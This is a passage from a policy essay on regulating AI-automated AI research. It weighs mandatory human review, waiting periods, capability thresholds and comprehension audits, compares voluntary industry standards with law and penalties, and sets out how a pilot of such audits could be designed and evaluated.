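A law that required people to review every change could become harmful if AI reviewers later became clearly more reliable, because developers would have to keep a slower and less accurate check. Monperrus thinks this is already true of mandatory code review in ordinary software. In the Swedish mammogram trial, AI support allowed people to do much less of the reading.

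This objection applies to some of the four proposals more than others. Disclosure rules wouldn't freeze any practice in place. Capability thresholds could let developers use whatever safeguards worked best, and OpenAI wants standards that leave room for different technical approaches. The waiting period doesn't require human review either, but it gets more burdensome as models improve. With a 90-day wait, a developer whose model made research ten times as fast would lose 81 days, because it would spend 90 days on work that would take 9 with the model. People worried about rapid self-improvement would see that delay as the purpose of the rule.

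Comprehension audits are the most exposed because they require human understanding by design, but they leave open how people acquire it. A team could have agents find every bug, write the documentation and explain the program, as long as someone could then answer the auditors' questions without the agents' help. Bodkin and colleagues would also exempt a developer that had a strong safety case for doing without human understanding.

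It is hard to decide when the evidence is strong enough to drop a human step. A developer in a hurry will be convinced early, while a regulator who would be blamed for an accident may never be. The rule could specify beforehand what evidence would be enough. For example, a regulator could stop requiring human review of small code changes once an outsider's tests of current models showed that AI review alone caught as many planted flaws as AI and human review together. The regulator could have the tests repeated for each new generation of models and restore the requirement if the result changed.

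Developers choose training recipes for frontier models too rarely to test those decisions this way, so a law could keep people responsible for them and let developers automate the review of thousands of small changes. If the law proved overcautious, it would delay a handful of decisions each year.

### Industry standards or law

Developers can agree on standards faster than a legislature can pass a law. In June, Amodei wrote that even the policies then under way were at least a year behind the technology. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called at the time for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated AI research. In September, he argued that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for legislation, so companies should set voluntary standards in parallel.

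Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. This could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. States may therefore continue to legislate first. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law to be a minimum that leaves states free to go further in many areas. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but a weak one that overrode state law could remove more protection than it added.

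Laws are easier to enforce than voluntary standards, which a developer can abandon when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. But a law helps only if breaking it is worse for the developer than obeying it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the penalty had to be more than 2 points. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial compared with the price of a large training run. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which is up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

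The power to block a model would deter developers more than most fines would, because blocking takes away the lead that a developer broke the rule to gain. This power is also easier to abuse. An agency could block a model for political reasons or to protect a competitor, so Amodei wants clear procedures for its use. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that followed the AI rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence.

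Competition law is another reason to involve governments. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. If several developers agreed not to train a more capable model before March, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel that limits what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

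An agreement on how to test researchers' understanding would be much less risky than an agreement on pace, because each company could still develop and release whatever it liked after passing. Companies could also send sensitive figures to an independent body instead of to each other. A law would remove most of the remaining risk, since developers wouldn't have to agree on anything between themselves. OpenAI's thresholds are harder to arrange as a private deal, because they are meant to stop companies from making more capable products until they meet a condition.

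Leading developers could also use shared standards or law to hold back competitors. They might propose a standard they already meet, or an audit that a smaller company can't afford. This is a reason to have outsiders write the test and publish how often each kind of company fails it.

Standards can come first and law later. Bodkin and colleagues want a voluntary pilot, then a standard, and eventually regulations that require accredited outside auditors. This would give legislators a tested procedure to adopt. But agents may have taken over much more of the research by the time the regulations are in place, so people would have to relearn work they had stopped following.

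### What a pilot would have to show

No frontier developer has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing notes. The pilot would succeed if the auditors agreed on at least 90% of their ratings, finished preparing on time in 90% of cases and scheduled 90% of meetings within the agreed period. Bodkin and colleagues would also survey the participants and check whether signs such as short reviews predicted gaps in understanding.

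Agreement of 90% is a weak test if almost everyone passes, because two auditors could reach it without noticing anything. If each passed 95% of topics and failed the other 5% at random, they would agree about 90.5% of the time. The pilot should therefore report how much more often the auditors agreed than they would have by chance, particularly about the gaps.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot audit that found no gaps in researchers' understanding couldn't show whether there were none or the audit had missed them. The developer could check this by also questioning people who had only read an AI-written summary of someone else's contribution. Other auditors would grade the transcripts without knowing who had done the work. If 14 of 20 summary readers failed and only 2 of 20 contributors did, the audit would clearly be detecting some gaps in understanding.

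The developer could then test whether understanding prevents mistakes by giving the audited teams programs with planted flaws and seeing whether the teams with better grades catch more of them. If they don't, the audit might be measuring how well people talk about their work.

A pilot for capability thresholds would be easier to start. Several developers could let an outsider measure their models' perplexity on the same secret text, per character instead of per token, and compare the results with a wide range of other tests. If models with similar perplexity had very different abilities, perplexity would be a poor basis for a legal limit. Anthropic could publish what its researchers learned about each new model during the 14-day waiting period, whether that changed what they did next, and how much capability research they postponed.

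The pilot of comprehension audits wouldn't restrict development, so it couldn't show whether a developer would accept a delay after a team failed. A developer could test this by agreeing in advance to hold back one real release if its team failed. It would let the auditors choose which contribution to audit, and it would publish the grade and the length of any delay.
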